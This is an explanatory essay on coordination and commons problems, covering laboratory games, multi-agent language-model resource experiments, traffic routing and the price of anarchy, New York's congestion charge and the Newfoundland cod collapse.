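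The largest rise in the bonus did not work best, as it should have if the bonus worked by changing what each employee stood to gain. At 14 pesetas, each colleague needs to be only about 71% likely to follow for raising effort to be worthwhile (Brandts and Cooper give 76%, but their payoffs imply the lower figure). Even so, zero effort remains the best reply to zero effort, so the bad equilibrium remains. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the rise served mainly as a signal that let each employee expect the others to try something new. Recovery usually required more than one employee to raise effort by at least 20 hours straight away.

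The bonus increase also had a lasting effect in some firms. After another ten rounds, the experimenters cut the bonus from 14 back to 6 in ten firms. Eight of these had a minimum effort above zero by then. Four of the eight kept or regained their level, and the other four slipped. However, Brandts and Cooper had helped their subjects by letting everybody see all four effort levels after each round. In a related experiment where employees learned only the minimum, they found that recoveries were much rarer.

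The third remedy is talk. Agranov's *Communication in Games* reviews experiments in which players send costless, non-binding messages before they act. In two-person stag hunts, most pairs move towards the better equilibrium when one player tells the other what he or she intends to do. Messages from both players can also work, but less consistently. Talk achieves little when only one player would gain from the better outcome.

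In *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) let groups of nine exchange messages in a game with the 1990 payoffs. Before each of eight rounds, every player sent a number from 1 to 7, and everybody saw how many players had sent each number. This helped groups coordinate on high effort, although the messages were not unanimous. One reason players may still doubt the messages is that announcing 7 costs nothing. A player who plans to choose 3 might also announce 7, because that player is never worse off when the others choose more. Weber cites other experiments in which large groups struggled even with communication. It probably matters who speaks and whether everyone can see that everyone else has heard, but few experimenters have compared these arrangements directly.

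In experiments by Riedl, an economist at Maastricht University, players could choose whom to interact with. Groups of every size he tested reached the efficient equilibrium. Players who made a high effort excluded those who did not, and the excluded players soon raised their effort. This remedy does more than reassure players, because it gives each of them a private reason to work harder.

### A shared pool, with talk and with fines

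Reassurance alone should fail in a commons problem, because a member who trusts the others to hold back still does best by taking more. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested this in *Covenants With and Without a Sword*. In every round, eight players each received tokens and divided them between a safe market, which paid 5 cents a token, and a shared pool. If the group put *X* tokens in the pool, each of those tokens paid 23 − *X*/4 cents. Each token added to the pool lowered the payment on every other token there by a quarter of a cent.

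The group earns the most when its members put 36 tokens in the pool. Each token then pays 14 cents, 9 more than in the safe market, so the group earns 324 cents more than it would from the safe market alone. In equilibrium, each player puts in eight tokens, for a total of 64. Each token then pays 7 cents, and the group's gain falls to 128 cents, about 40% of the maximum. At 72 tokens, the pool pays no more per token than the safe market.

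The experimenters measured a group's yield as the share of those 324 cents it obtained. In the harder version, each player had 25 tokens a round, enough for the group to overuse the pool badly.

| Conditions, with 25 tokens each | Yield | Yield after fines and fees |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| One chance to talk | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated chances to talk | 73% | 73% |
| Fines, no talk | 37% | 9% |
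| One chance to talk, fines imposed by the experimenter | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, and fines the group chose for itself | 93% | 90% |

When players could not talk to each other, the groups did worse than the equilibrium, and reasonable choices explain only part of the loss. Best replies account for a fall from 100% to about 40%, but not the further fall to 21%, so some players must have put in more tokens than was in their own interest. Players tended to add tokens until the pool paid less than the safe market, pull back, and then start again.

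Talking helped much more than the theory of best replies predicts. The experimenters did not enforce promises, and a player who expected the others to keep theirs could earn more by breaking his own. Many players kept their promises anyway. When players had only 10 tokens each, and so could do less damage, groups that talked repeatedly came close to the maximum. The herders in the earlier example would have broken such an agreement at once because they care only about their own income. Real people may also dislike breaking their word, or fear that one breach will end the agreement.

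Groups whose players could fine each other but not talk ended up with less than groups that had no fines. Players could pay a small fee to impose a larger fine on someone else, and they did so often, although a purely selfish player would have left that expense to the others. Most fines fell on heavy users of the pool, but some looked like revenge. The pool yielded more than before, but the fines and fees exceeded the gain. Fines did far more good when the players had first agreed how much each could take.

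The groups that chose their own fines did best, and they had to impose very few. This is encouraging evidence for self-government, which some villages have practised for centuries, but it does not prove that the fines caused the success, because the groups that voted for them may have been more cooperative from the start. Groups that had the same choice and rejected fines obtained only 56%.

### When nobody knows the limit

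In all these experiments the players knew how the resource would respond to them. Other experiments have added chance as an outside cause. In *Resource Dilemmas with Environmental Uncertainty and Asymmetric Players*, Budescu, Rapoport and Suleiman (1990) studied groups whose members each request a share of a common pool. If the requests total no more than the pool contains, everyone gets what they asked for, and otherwise nobody gets anything.

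Suppose five players know that the pool holds 500 units. If each asks for 100, nobody can gain by changing alone, because a larger request would leave everyone with nothing. Other divisions are equilibria too, but equal shares are an obvious choice. Now suppose the pool is equally likely to hold any amount from 0 to 1,000, so the average is still 500. A group that chooses together should again ask for 500 in total, which succeeds half the time and gives each player 50 on average.

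But this agreement is no longer stable. If the other four ask for 100 each, the fifth does best by asking for 300. The total rises to 700 and the chance of success falls to 30%, so the fifth player expects 90 and the others expect 30 each. In equilibrium, each player asks for about 167, the requests succeed only one time in six, and each player can expect about 28. When the size was known, asking for one unit too many left everyone with nothing, including the player who asked for it, but when the size is uncertain, an extra unit only slightly raises a risk that all five share.

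Budescu and his colleagues found that players asked for more when the range of possible pool sizes was wider. Part of the reason may be wishful thinking, since people in these experiments also tend to overestimate the size of an uncertain pool. It is impossible to tell from the requests alone whether a player is being optimistic or making a best reply.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty*, studied the same difficulty using a game about preventing a disaster. Each of ten players had ten chips worth 10 cents and ten chips worth 1 euro. Each chip contributed paid 5 cents to every member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost 15 euros. Players could announce proposals and pledges beforehand, but these were not binding.

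When players know the threshold, this is a coordination problem. If the other nine give 15 chips each, the tenth saves at most 6 euros by giving nothing but loses 15 euros, so giving 15 chips is a best reply. If the others give nothing, giving nothing is also a best reply. Most groups that knew the threshold reached it. Making the loss uncertain, anywhere between 10 and 20 euros, changed little, because the group still needed every player's contribution.

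In another version, the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Each extra chip in that range lowers the risk of disaster by one percentage point, which saves each player 15 cents on average. With the 5-cent return, a chip brings its giver 20 cents and the whole group 2 euros. The ten-cent chips can take the group only to 100, so going further requires euro chips, and each player gains by keeping those whatever the others do. This creates a commons problem. Contributions collapsed, and the average group did not even reach 100 chips, the lowest possible threshold.

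The two comparisons from the previous section show how the causes worked together. The table gives each player's average gain or loss, assuming that players who choose separately reach the better equilibrium if there is one:

| | Threshold known to be 150 | Threshold between 100 and 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Players choose together | +€1.50 | −€1.00 |
| Players choose separately | +€1.50 | −€15.00 |

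Uncertainty alone costs each player €2.50, because a group that chooses together should contribute all 200 chips to be safe. Choosing separately costs nothing if there is no uncertainty. Together they cost €16.50, of which €14.00 comes from their interaction. Someone who looked only at the missing information, or only at the players' selfishness, could therefore attribute most of the loss to that one cause. Real groups contributed more than the zero predicted in equilibrium, which reduced the loss slightly but did not prevent the disaster.

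A little uncertainty about the threshold need not prevent cooperation. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, each chip given within that range is worth 15/*w* euros to its giver in lower risk, plus 5 cents. That exceeds the chip's 1 euro cost when *w* is below about 16. *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested ranges of different widths. Groups often avoided the disaster when the range was narrow but almost never did when it was wide. Better measurement of a danger may therefore have no effect for years and then suddenly make cooperation possible. This depends on the threshold being sharp, because where damage rises gradually, a group may have no clear target to coordinate on, even with perfect information.

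### Language models as subjects

Since 2024, researchers have also run commons experiments on groups of language-model agents, programs that use a text-generating AI model to choose each action. The usual starting point is GovSim, a simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti and colleagues, 2024) in which most groups failed to preserve a renewable resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) set a stricter test. Four copies of one model shared an energy reserve for 24 rounds without communicating, each instructed to keep its own electricity running. The researchers held demand constant at 11 units a round and varied only how fast the reserve refilled. All three models tested preserved the reserve when its maximum refill could cover demand. When the maximum refill was about 9 units a round, 29 of 30 groups emptied it. Almost all the resulting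 shortage came in the second half of the run and fell on the same agents that had caused it. A single policy for all four agents would have kept the reserve healthy, so the depletion required both scarcity and separate choices.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call this a coordination failure, loosely meaning an avoidable bad outcome, but the agents may not have been acting reasonably. The researchers calculated that even self-interested agents would have preserved the reserve if they had given enough weight to later rounds. The models behaved as if they gave those rounds too little weight, but they could also have planned badly or misunderstood how the reserve refilled. More reasoning greatly reduced depletion for one model but did not help the other two. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, November 2026) compared separate and joint choice more directly, in four simulated settings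 with shared resources. Groups did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Training agents on a shared reward does not reliably solve the problem either. In *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), this training did not improve cooperation uniformly, and cooperation still depended on incentives and enforcement.

Such experiments are easy to repeat, and the researcher can change one condition at a time. They can show that a set of rules is enough to make some kinds of decision-maker fail, which helps researchers find flaws in a design before people try it, but they cannot show how often people would fail under the same rules. Four copies of one model vary less than four strangers because they share the same habits and blind spots. A model has no livelihood to protect and no neighbours to face the next day, and its training data may have included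 Hardin's pasture. How patiently or selfishly it acts also depends partly on the wording of its instructions. In the experiments of Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, groups that could talk did better than theory predicts for selfish players, and tests on agents instructed to look after themselves could not have revealed this.

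## Road traffic and the new road that slows every driver

Road traffic is one of the few everyday cases that closely resemble these laboratory games. Engineers know roughly how much traffic slows as more cars join a road, so they can estimate how long the same drivers would take if someone assigned their routes.

The English economist Arthur Pigou described the basic example in 1920. In a simplified version, two roads lead from a suburb to a city. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes an hour multiplied by the share of drivers on it, so it takes 60 minutes if everybody uses it and 30 minutes if half of them do. Since the narrow road never takes more than an hour, no driver can lose by choosing it. So everybody takes it and spends an hour driving. If the drivers split evenly, half would still spend an hour but the other half only 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes.

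If a share *x* of the drivers takes the narrow road, the average time is *x*² + (1 − *x*) hours, which is lowest when *x* is one-half. At that point, a driver who switches to the narrow road saves 30 minutes but delays the drivers already there by a total of 30 minutes. Any further drivers who switch delay the others by more than they save themselves, but they have no reason to take this externality into account.

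The even split makes nobody slower, but only half the drivers gain from it. For all of them to gain, they would have to take turns on the narrow road, so that each averaged 45 minutes.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the total travel time in equilibrium divided by the lowest total that the same drivers could achieve together. If there are several equilibria, the definition uses the worst one. On Pigou's roads the ratio is 60/45, or 4/3. Because both figures assume the same roads and the same number of drivers, the ratio measures only the loss from drivers choosing their routes separately. A slow road network can still have a ratio of 1 if no other choice of routes would reduce the total travel time.

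Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 in a network of any size if the delay on each road is linear, meaning a fixed time plus an amount proportional to the traffic. Pigou's two-road example reaches this limit.

Real roads jam more abruptly. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) gives formulas that put the limit at about 1.63 when delay rises with the square of traffic and 1.90 when it rises with the cube. For the fourth power the limit is 2.151, and it keeps growing with higher powers. *Routing Games in the Wild* (2017) estimates that a rise from 4/3 to 2.151 would waste about 730,000 working hours a day in Singapore.

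These limits are worst cases that require a particular amount of traffic. If half as many drivers set out on Pigou's roads, the ratio falls to 1, because it is then best for all of them to take the narrow road. If twice as many set out, it falls to 1.14, because half of them choose the wide road. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) describes a similar pattern in studies of Boston, London and New York, where the ratio is 1 in light traffic, rises and fluctuates in the middle, and returns to 1 in heavy traffic. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) shows that this pattern is not universal by constructing a simple set of parallel roads on which the ratio stays above 1 at every level of traffic.

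### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can slow everyone down. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, through town A or town B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it, while the road from A to End is wide and always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. The drivers divide evenly, since if one route were slower, some would switch. Each spends 20 minutes on a narrow road and 45 on a wide one, or 65 minutes in all.

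A free link then opens between A and B, and crossing it takes no time. The first driver to try it uses both narrow roads and arrives in about 40 minutes. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, which is less than the 45 minutes on the other roads, so the route over the link is the quickest whatever the others do. Everybody takes it and needs 80 minutes, while a driver who goes back to an old route needs 85. This is a commons problem in the strict sense, and all 4,000 drivers would each save 15 minutes if the link closed.

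A controller with the power to assign routes could reduce the average travel time slightly by sending 500 drivers over the link and dividing the other 3,500 evenly between the old routes.

| Average journey in minutes | No link | Link open |
|---|---|---|
| A controller assigns the routes | 65 | 64.7 |
| Each driver chooses a route | 65 | 80 |

Drivers choosing their own routes did no harm before the link opened, and the link helps a little when few drivers use it. The harm arises only when the link is open and drivers choose for themselves whether to use it. An outside change that is good in itself can therefore hurt a group because of how its members respond.

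The effect of this link depends on the number of drivers. It would speed everyone up with fewer than 3,000 drivers and slow everyone down with between 3,000 and 9,000. Above 9,000, nobody would use it. A real link of this kind could be useful at night and harmful in the rush hour.

### Estimates from real cities

In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2007), Youn, Jeong and Gastner looked for both effects on maps of real cities. Their map of Boston had 246 one-way stretches of main road. They counted the lanes, assumed a speed limit of 35 miles per hour everywhere, and used a standard engineering formula in which delay rises with the tenth power of traffic. They calculated how drivers travelling between two chosen places would divide themselves among the routes, and how a controller would divide them.

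The ratio peaked at 1.30 in Boston, with 10,000 vehicles an hour going from Harvard Square to Boston Common. It peaked at 1.24 for a journey across London and 1.28 for one across New York. The theoretical limit for a delay curve this steep is about 3.5, so all three cities did far better than the worst case. A ratio of 1.30 means that Boston's drivers take 30% longer than necessary, so they waste 23% of the time they actually spend travelling, not 30% as Youn and colleagues write.

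These figures come from simulations at the worst level of traffic, with every car making the same journey. Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016) relied less on assumptions in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*. They used traffic records from eastern Massachusetts to infer where drivers were going and what they preferred.

Evidence on actual journeys comes from Singapore, where a national science project recorded the daily movements of thousands of students. In *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) identified each student's mode of transport, route to school and alternatives, and put the price of anarchy between 1.11 and 1.22. Most students' usual routes were nearly as quick as any available to them, yet the group still lost time. *When is selfish routing bad?* notes that the method gives an upper estimate, so the true ratio is probably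 lower. School journeys by car, bus and metro may also differ from the rest of the city's traffic.

### Roads that closed

Youn and colleagues also recalculated the journeys with one road closed at a time. Braess's paradox occurred in all three cities but was uncommon. Closing any one of 6 roads in Boston, 7 of 217 in London or 12 of 319 in New York would have sped up the remaining traffic, while most other closures would have slowed it. These roads would have been different for a different journey.

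Actual closures are harder to interpret. After Stuttgart invested in new roads in 1969, traffic did not improve until the city closed a section of new road. Congestion eased when New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990, but Earth Day fell on a Sunday that year, so the closure is weak evidence about weekday traffic. Youn and colleagues described the field evidence for the paradox as "sketchy".

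In a more lasting example, traffic around Seoul sped up after the city removed the Cheonggye Expressway to restore the stream underneath. Braess's paradox requires the same drivers to arrive sooner after a road closes, but a closure can also reduce the number of cars. After fire destroyed a bridge in Rouen in 2012, the other bridges became busier, but the total number of cars crossing fell over the next two years. If people in Seoul also gave up some trips, traffic may have sped up because there were fewer cars, rather than because drivers took better routes.

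### When the number of drivers changes

The Rouen bridge illustrates the main objection to the price of anarchy, which is that it treats the number of trips as fixed. People drive more when roads get faster, which planners call induced demand. When roads get slower, some people take the train, travel at another time or stay at home.

Suppose 2,000 commuters can take either a train, which always takes an hour, or a road, which takes 60 minutes with 1,000 drivers and proportionally less with fewer. In equilibrium, 1,000 people drive and everybody takes an hour. An analyst who treats those 1,000 drivers as fixed will find a ratio of 1, because there is only one road to put them on, and will miss the loss from having too many people on it. If 500 of them took the train instead, the other 500 could drive in 30 minutes and nobody would be slower. With the train included, the commuters spend 2,000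 hours when they could spend 1,750, a ratio of 1.14.

If the city widens the road so that it can carry twice as many cars at any given speed, all 2,000 commuters drive and each still takes an hour, so the widening helps nobody. The ratio rises to 1.33 because the commuters spend 2,000 hours in total, when they could now spend as little as 1,500. A higher ratio can therefore mean that the lowest possible total has fallen, even though nobody's journey has become longer.

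Flexible demand also makes Braess's paradox less severe. Some of the 4,000 drivers would give up a journey that took 80 minutes, which would shorten it for the rest. However, total travel time then no longer adequately measures the loss, because it leaves out the trips that people give up. Hierons's model of New York therefore compares the equilibrium with the outcome that is best for people's welfare, and lets people change their routes, means of transport and locations.

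A toll, unlike a wider road, would keep traffic fast. If the original road charged a toll that each commuter considered as bad as 30 minutes of travel, only 500 people would drive, and they would arrive in 30 minutes. The toll would continue to deter everyone else. But the drivers would be no better off than the train passengers, because the toll would cancel out the time they saved. The entire gain would go to whoever collected the toll, and the commuters would benefit only if the money was spent on them.

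### New York's congestion charge

New York has been doing this since 5 January 2025. Drivers of most cars pay $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at busy hours and $2.25 overnight, at most once a day. The charge is 75 cents a trip for taxis and $1.50 for Uber and Lyft cars. It changes the drivers' payoffs, as a fine on second cows would have changed the herders'.

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) collects the charge and runs the subway. Its *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) found that about 11% fewer vehicles entered the zone between January and October 2025 than the MTA would have expected without the charge. The distance driven inside the zone fell by an estimated 7.1% from the year before. In an MTA announcement on the charge's first anniversary, Governor Kathy Hochul put the full-year reduction at 27 million vehicles. The clearest sign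 that price mattered is that weekday entries rose in the hour before the $9 rate begins at 5 a.m. and fell sharply in the hour after.

The 11% depends on the MTA's estimate of normal traffic, which it based on counts from one October Wednesday in 2022 and one in 2023, adjusted for the season. Later counts are easier to compare because they come from the same cameras. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), an analysis by an independent data site, found that traffic had fallen further, with weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 another 3.4% below the same months of 2025.

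It is less clear how much faster the streets became. The MTA found that speeds at charged hours were 4.6% higher than a year earlier, but many other things may also have changed. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) tried to remove those influences. Using Google Maps data, they predicted New York's speeds without the charge from a weighted mix of other large American cities whose traffic speeds had risen and fallen with New York's before it began. Actual speeds in the zone were 11% higher than predicted. The gain was 15% in the first four months and 10% afterwards, perhaps because some drivers returned once they learned the streets were faster.

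In an earlier version of the study, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025) reported that speeds had risen 18%, from 8.2 to 9.7 miles per hour. But traffic had also sped up in the comparison cities that winter, so they attributed only a 15% increase to the charge.

Taxi data look less favourable. At the Transportation Research Board's webinar *New York City Congestion Pricing* (2026), the Citizens Budget Commission, a local research group, presented an analysis of trip records in which the average speed of trips entirely inside the zone rose only from 8.45 to 8.50 miles per hour. SparkyData notes that the city's measure of yellow-taxi speeds has since fallen to 6.5 miles per hour, the lowest in the city's open records. Neither figure shows what would have happened without the charge, and both could be consistent with the Google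 Maps estimate if the streets would otherwise have slowed down. Streets can also slow down even when fewer cars enter the zone. Entries have fallen by about a quarter since the late 1990s, yet taxis slowed during the 2010s. Taxis and other hired cars, which pay far less than private drivers, now make up more than a third of weekday entries.

In 2026, Cook and colleagues found little sign that drivers were clogging the roads around the zone to avoid paying, as opponents had warned they would. Speeds rose by 6.4% on roads where at least 80% of drivers had been on trips through the zone. Even on highways and other main roads where fewer than 20% had been, speeds rose by 1 to 1.5%. A cancelled trip into Manhattan frees space all along the route. How much this helps depends on how close each road is to jamming. In the first two months, traffic density fell by similar amounts on the Queensboro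 Bridge and in the Holland Tunnel, but speeds rose by over 5 miles per hour more on the bridge than in the tunnel, because removing a few cars made a larger difference there.

One study's results differ sharply from the rest. Prajapati (2026), in *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes*, compared streets in the zone with Manhattan streets just north of it and estimated that the charge cut traffic by 42%. Traffic on the East River bridges appeared to rise by 25%, which is hard to reconcile with an 11% fall in entries or with the MTA's estimate that driving on the bridges and tunnels into the zone fell by about 4%. The 42% is also larger than Prajapati's estimates for both peak hours (38%) and off-peak hours (27%), although a figure for all hours should normally lie between them.

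The choice of comparison streets may be part of the problem, because drivers who avoid the zone may end up on the streets next to it. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) found that this kind of choice can make an effect appear where there may be none. Visits to Manhattan seemed to fall by 6.5% when the paper compared it with other parts of New York chosen by geography, but it found no significant change when it grouped places by how people move between them to allow for such spillovers.

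Most drivers who pay the full $9 charge are probably worse off, unless they value the public transport improvements it funds. The charge raised $578 million in 2025. Cook and colleagues estimate that trips into the zone became 3.7% faster and trips out of it 6.2% faster. The average trip in used to take 36 minutes, so a driver whose trip home takes equally long saves about three and a half minutes a day. A driver would have to value time at about $160 an hour for that saving to be worth $9. Drivers on trips that carry no charge save less time each, but there are so many of them that their savings make up most of the total gain to drivers.

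The charge was also unpopular at first. Only 29% of New York's residents supported it in December 2024. Support for Stockholm's charge rose from 36% before it began to 66% a year later, and opinion in New York has improved since the launch too. Cook and colleagues mention one explanation, which is that people find it hard to predict how a charge will change everyone else's driving.

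## The Newfoundland cod collapse, with heavy fishing and cold water as rival causes

A fishing fleet that takes too much leaves fewer fish to breed, so the loss carries over into later years. The northern cod, which live off Newfoundland and southern Labrador, supported one of the world's largest fisheries until the stock collapsed in the early 1990s. Some scientists blame the fleets, while others give more weight to a spell of very cold water, which the fleets could not have prevented.

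### From factory trawlers to a closed fishery

For centuries, crews took less than 250,000 tonnes of cod a year. After the Second World War, large trawlers began dragging nets along the sea floor far from shore. Many were foreign ships that could process and freeze the catch on board. About a thousand were working in the northwest Atlantic by the early 1960s, according to *Who Took the Fish from the Goddamn Water?*, a history of the collapse published by the Newfoundland news site The Independent. The catch reached 810,000 tonnes in 1968, about three times the 1950s average, and had fallen to 138,500 tonnes by 1978. The biologists Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers estimated that fleets took as much northern cod between 1960 and 1975 as in the 250 years after 1500.

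Canada took control of the waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast in 1977 and set yearly quotas. The stock partly recovered and catches rose again, but in the early 1990s the cod almost disappeared. On 1 July 1992 an angry crowd in the village of Bay Bulls confronted the fisheries minister, John Crosbie, who shouted back that he "didn't take the fish from the goddamn water". He closed the fishery the next day. About 30,000 people, some 12% of the province's workforce, lost their jobs.

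The government expected the closure to last two years, but it lasted 32. Canada reopened the commercial fishery in 2024 with a quota of 18,000 tonnes and has since raised it to 59,000.

### The Gordon-Schaefer model

The standard model of an overfished stock combines work that the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon and the American biologist Milner Schaefer each published in 1954. A stock of size *X* grows each year by *rX*(1 − *X*/*K*), where *r* is the growth rate of a very small stock and *K* is the largest stock the sea can support. If *r* is 0.4 and *K* is 100, a stock of 50 grows by 10 a year, the most possible. Smaller stocks grow by less because they have fewer breeders, and larger ones because they run short of food.

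The catch depends on effort, the amount of fishing the fleet does. The share of the stock that one unit of effort takes in a year is called the catchability. Here it is 0.01, or 1%, so 16 units take 16%. Each unit of fish sells for 1 and each unit of effort costs 0.2.

Under open access, where anyone may fish without limit, boats keep joining as long as fishing pays. One unit of effort earns 0.01*X*, where *X* is the stock, and costs 0.2, so fishing stops paying when the stock falls to 20. A stock of 20 grows by 6.4 a year. Catching that growth takes 32 units of effort, which cost 6.4, so the fleet makes no profit.

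If the fleet decided together, it would earn the highest steady profit by holding the stock at 60. Profit is zero at a stock of 20, where fish are too scarce, and at 100, where the fleet catches nothing. Between them it follows a parabola that peaks halfway. Holding the stock at 60 takes 16 units of effort and brings in a catch of 9.6 at a cost of 3.2, for a profit of 6.4. This coordinated benchmark takes half the effort of the uncoordinated fleet and brings in 50% more fish. Real fisheries can also pass the point where more effort brings in less. Galbraith (2017) describes a world catch that appears to have peaked in the 1990s although fishing effort kept rising.

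Now let cold water halve the growth rate to 0.2. The table gives the stock that each kind of fleet eventually leaves:

| Fleet | Stock in normal water | Stock in cold water |
|---|---|---|
| Effort stays at 32 | 20 | 0 |
| Effort stays at 16 | 60 | 20 |
| Boats leave when they lose money | 20 | 20 |
| Fleet chooses its effort together | 60 | 60 |

With effort held at 32, the fleet takes 32% of the stock each year. In cold water the stock can grow by at most 20% a year, so it shrinks to nothing. Neither cause destroys the fishery alone, because heavy fishing in normal water leaves a stock of 20, and so does cold water with effort held at 16.

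The third row shows why the model should be applied cautiously. Even in cold water, the stock survives because boats leave when they lose money, which cuts effort by half. Extinction requires something that keeps crews fishing at a loss, such as subsidies or boat debts, or something that makes scarce fish easier to catch. A fleet that set its effort jointly in cold water would cut it to 8 and keep the stock at 60. Its profit would fall by half, to 3.2, and that drop is the only part of the loss it could not have avoided.

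### How unusual was the cold?

In 2025, the oceanographer Frédéric Cyr and seven colleagues from the federal fisheries department made the fullest case for climate as a cause of the collapse. They used 75 years of data to divide the region's climate into warm and cold phases lasting 3 to 20 years. In *Climate hiccups and fisheries management headaches*, Cyr explains that cod, their prey and the plankton at the base of the food chain all did better in warm phases, while snow crab and shrimp did better in cold ones. The coldest year since regular monitoring began after the war was 1991, just before the closure, and the second coldest was 1972, around the time of the first big decline. Cyr also suspects that a long warm spell before the record catches of the 1960s delayed the damage from overfishing.

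In Memorial University's *Shifting environmental conditions contribute to northern cod collapse and recovery* (2025), Cyr and his colleagues report that several other bottom-dwelling species collapsed together with the cod, including some that no fleet was targeting. This is some of the best evidence that fishing for cod was not the whole explanation, but it is not conclusive, because trawlers also kill fish they are not targeting. The researchers accept that overfishing was a significant cause.

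Hutchings and Myers argued in 1994 that the cold explained very little of the collapse. Hutchings (2022), in *Tensions in the communication of science advice on fish and fisheries*, reviewed their evidence. At a monitoring station near St. John's, the sea surface in 1991 was unusually cold compared with records since the 1940s, but temperatures between 50 metres down and the sea floor were not unusual. Older records also showed that the cod had lived through colder water, for longer, between the mid-19th century and the early 20th, apparently without great harm to the stock or the catch.

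Cold water might also have reduced the supply of young fish. In *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman examined six collapsed cod populations in Atlantic Canada. They found no sign that the generations that should have supplied most of the breeding fish at the time of the collapse were smaller than earlier ones, and they calculated that they would almost certainly have detected an overall fall of 20%. This is a serious objection to the idea that cold water reduced the supply of young fish, but it does not address whether cold or hunger killed adult fish.

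The two sides disagree less about temperature than they seem to. The year 1991 is extreme in Cyr's records, which begin around 1950, but Hutchings looked back another hundred years. Together, their histories resemble the first two rows of the table. In the 19th century the water was cold and fishing was much lighter, and the stock survived. In the 1960s the water was warm and fishing was extremely heavy, and the stock shrank badly but did not vanish. In the early 1990s cold water and heavy fishing hit a stock that was already depleted, and it collapsed. Nobody surveyed the cod in 1880, so the 19th-century account depends on old catch records and estimates based on them.

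Hutchings came to a similar position. In a 1996 review he named excessive fishing as the only significant cause, but he later objected to treating overfishing and the environment as "alternative or additive" causes of decline. He argued that a small stock is more vulnerable than a large one to cold, hunger and bad luck, so heavy fishing could have made an ordinary cold spell dangerous.

### Deaths that nobody recorded

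In 1992, Fisheries and Oceans Canada attributed the cod's decline "primarily to ecological factors". The department's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) now associates the collapse of the region's marine life with both extreme cold and overfishing.

The assessment estimates that fishing killed more adult cod than natural causes did for most of the 1950s to the 1980s. The estimated natural death rate for cod aged five or more then rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992–94. These are continuous rates. Without fishing, about a third of the fish would die in a year at a rate of 0.4, and 92% would die at a rate of 2.5.

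Nobody sees most of these deaths, so scientists estimate how many fish disappear between one survey and the next, subtract the catch, and attribute the rest to nature. Suppose a population of 100 cod falls to 20 in a year and the fleets report catching 30. The other 50 seem to have died naturally. But if crews also threw 30 small cod back dead without reporting them, only 20 died naturally. The department's model allows for some unreported catch, but the size of that allowance is also an estimate.

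In 2019, the fisheries scientists George Rose and Carl Walters ran the department's data through a different model. They found that fishing played a substantially greater role, and suggested that unreported foreign catches and discarded small fish had contributed to the decline, according to The Independent's *How Many Fish Are in the Sea?* Hutchings, Rose and their colleague Peter Shelton added that natural deaths on the scale the department proposed would be "without precedent" for a fish that lives and breeds as cod do.

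Jake Rice, the department's chief scientist for many years, disputes part of this. He told Sustainable Fisheries UW, a University of Washington website, that patrols had shown foreign overfishing could not be the main cause. A hidden catch is also less likely to explain all the deaths, because most of the peak came after the closure. But cod that swam out of the survey area would also be counted as dead. According to the record on openparliament.ca, Murdoch McAllister, another fisheries scientist, told a parliamentary committee that studies consistently found a very big spike in natural deaths around 1990, but "we don't know why."

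### Capelin and seals

Hunger is one possible cause. Capelin, small fish that are the cod's main food, collapsed in 1991 and have never returned to their old numbers. A 1990 survey found six million tonnes of them, but by 2022 there were only about 200,000 tonnes. *Bottom-Up Regulation of Capelin, a Keystone Forage Species* traced their numbers to physical conditions in the sea, which affect the plankton that capelin eat. If so, cold water could have starved the cod by reducing the supply of capelin, even if the cold did not harm the cod directly.

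The department finds that natural deaths among cod rise when capelin become scarce. In *Identifying and assessing nonlinear drivers of capelin and Atlantic cod population dynamics*, Steele, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested 12 possible influences on the two species between 1984 and 2019. Long-term climate was the strongest climatic influence on both, and more capelin meant more cod. The same method implied that larger catches lead to more cod. Steele and colleagues rejected that result because catches rise when there are more fish to catch, a version of the reflection problem. Their data leave out the heavy fishing of the 1960s and 1970s, so the study cannot show how much fishing mattered compared with climate.

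A shortage of capelin cannot explain the early part of the decline either, because research surveys show cod becoming scarcer through the 1980s, while capelin were still plentiful.

Many fishers blame harp seals, whose numbers have tripled in 50 years to about 7.6 million. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Science Advisory Report 2019/050* (2019) concluded that seals were not a significant cause of northern cod deaths between 1985 and 2007. The department's scientists argue that the seals cannot have depended on cod, because they kept multiplying after the cod collapsed. That argument is weaker than it looks, because a predator with plenty of other food can go on eating a scarce fish. Rice thinks the evidence is still too weak to rule out either seals or a shortage of capelin as a major cause of cod deaths.

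### Good catches from a shrinking stock

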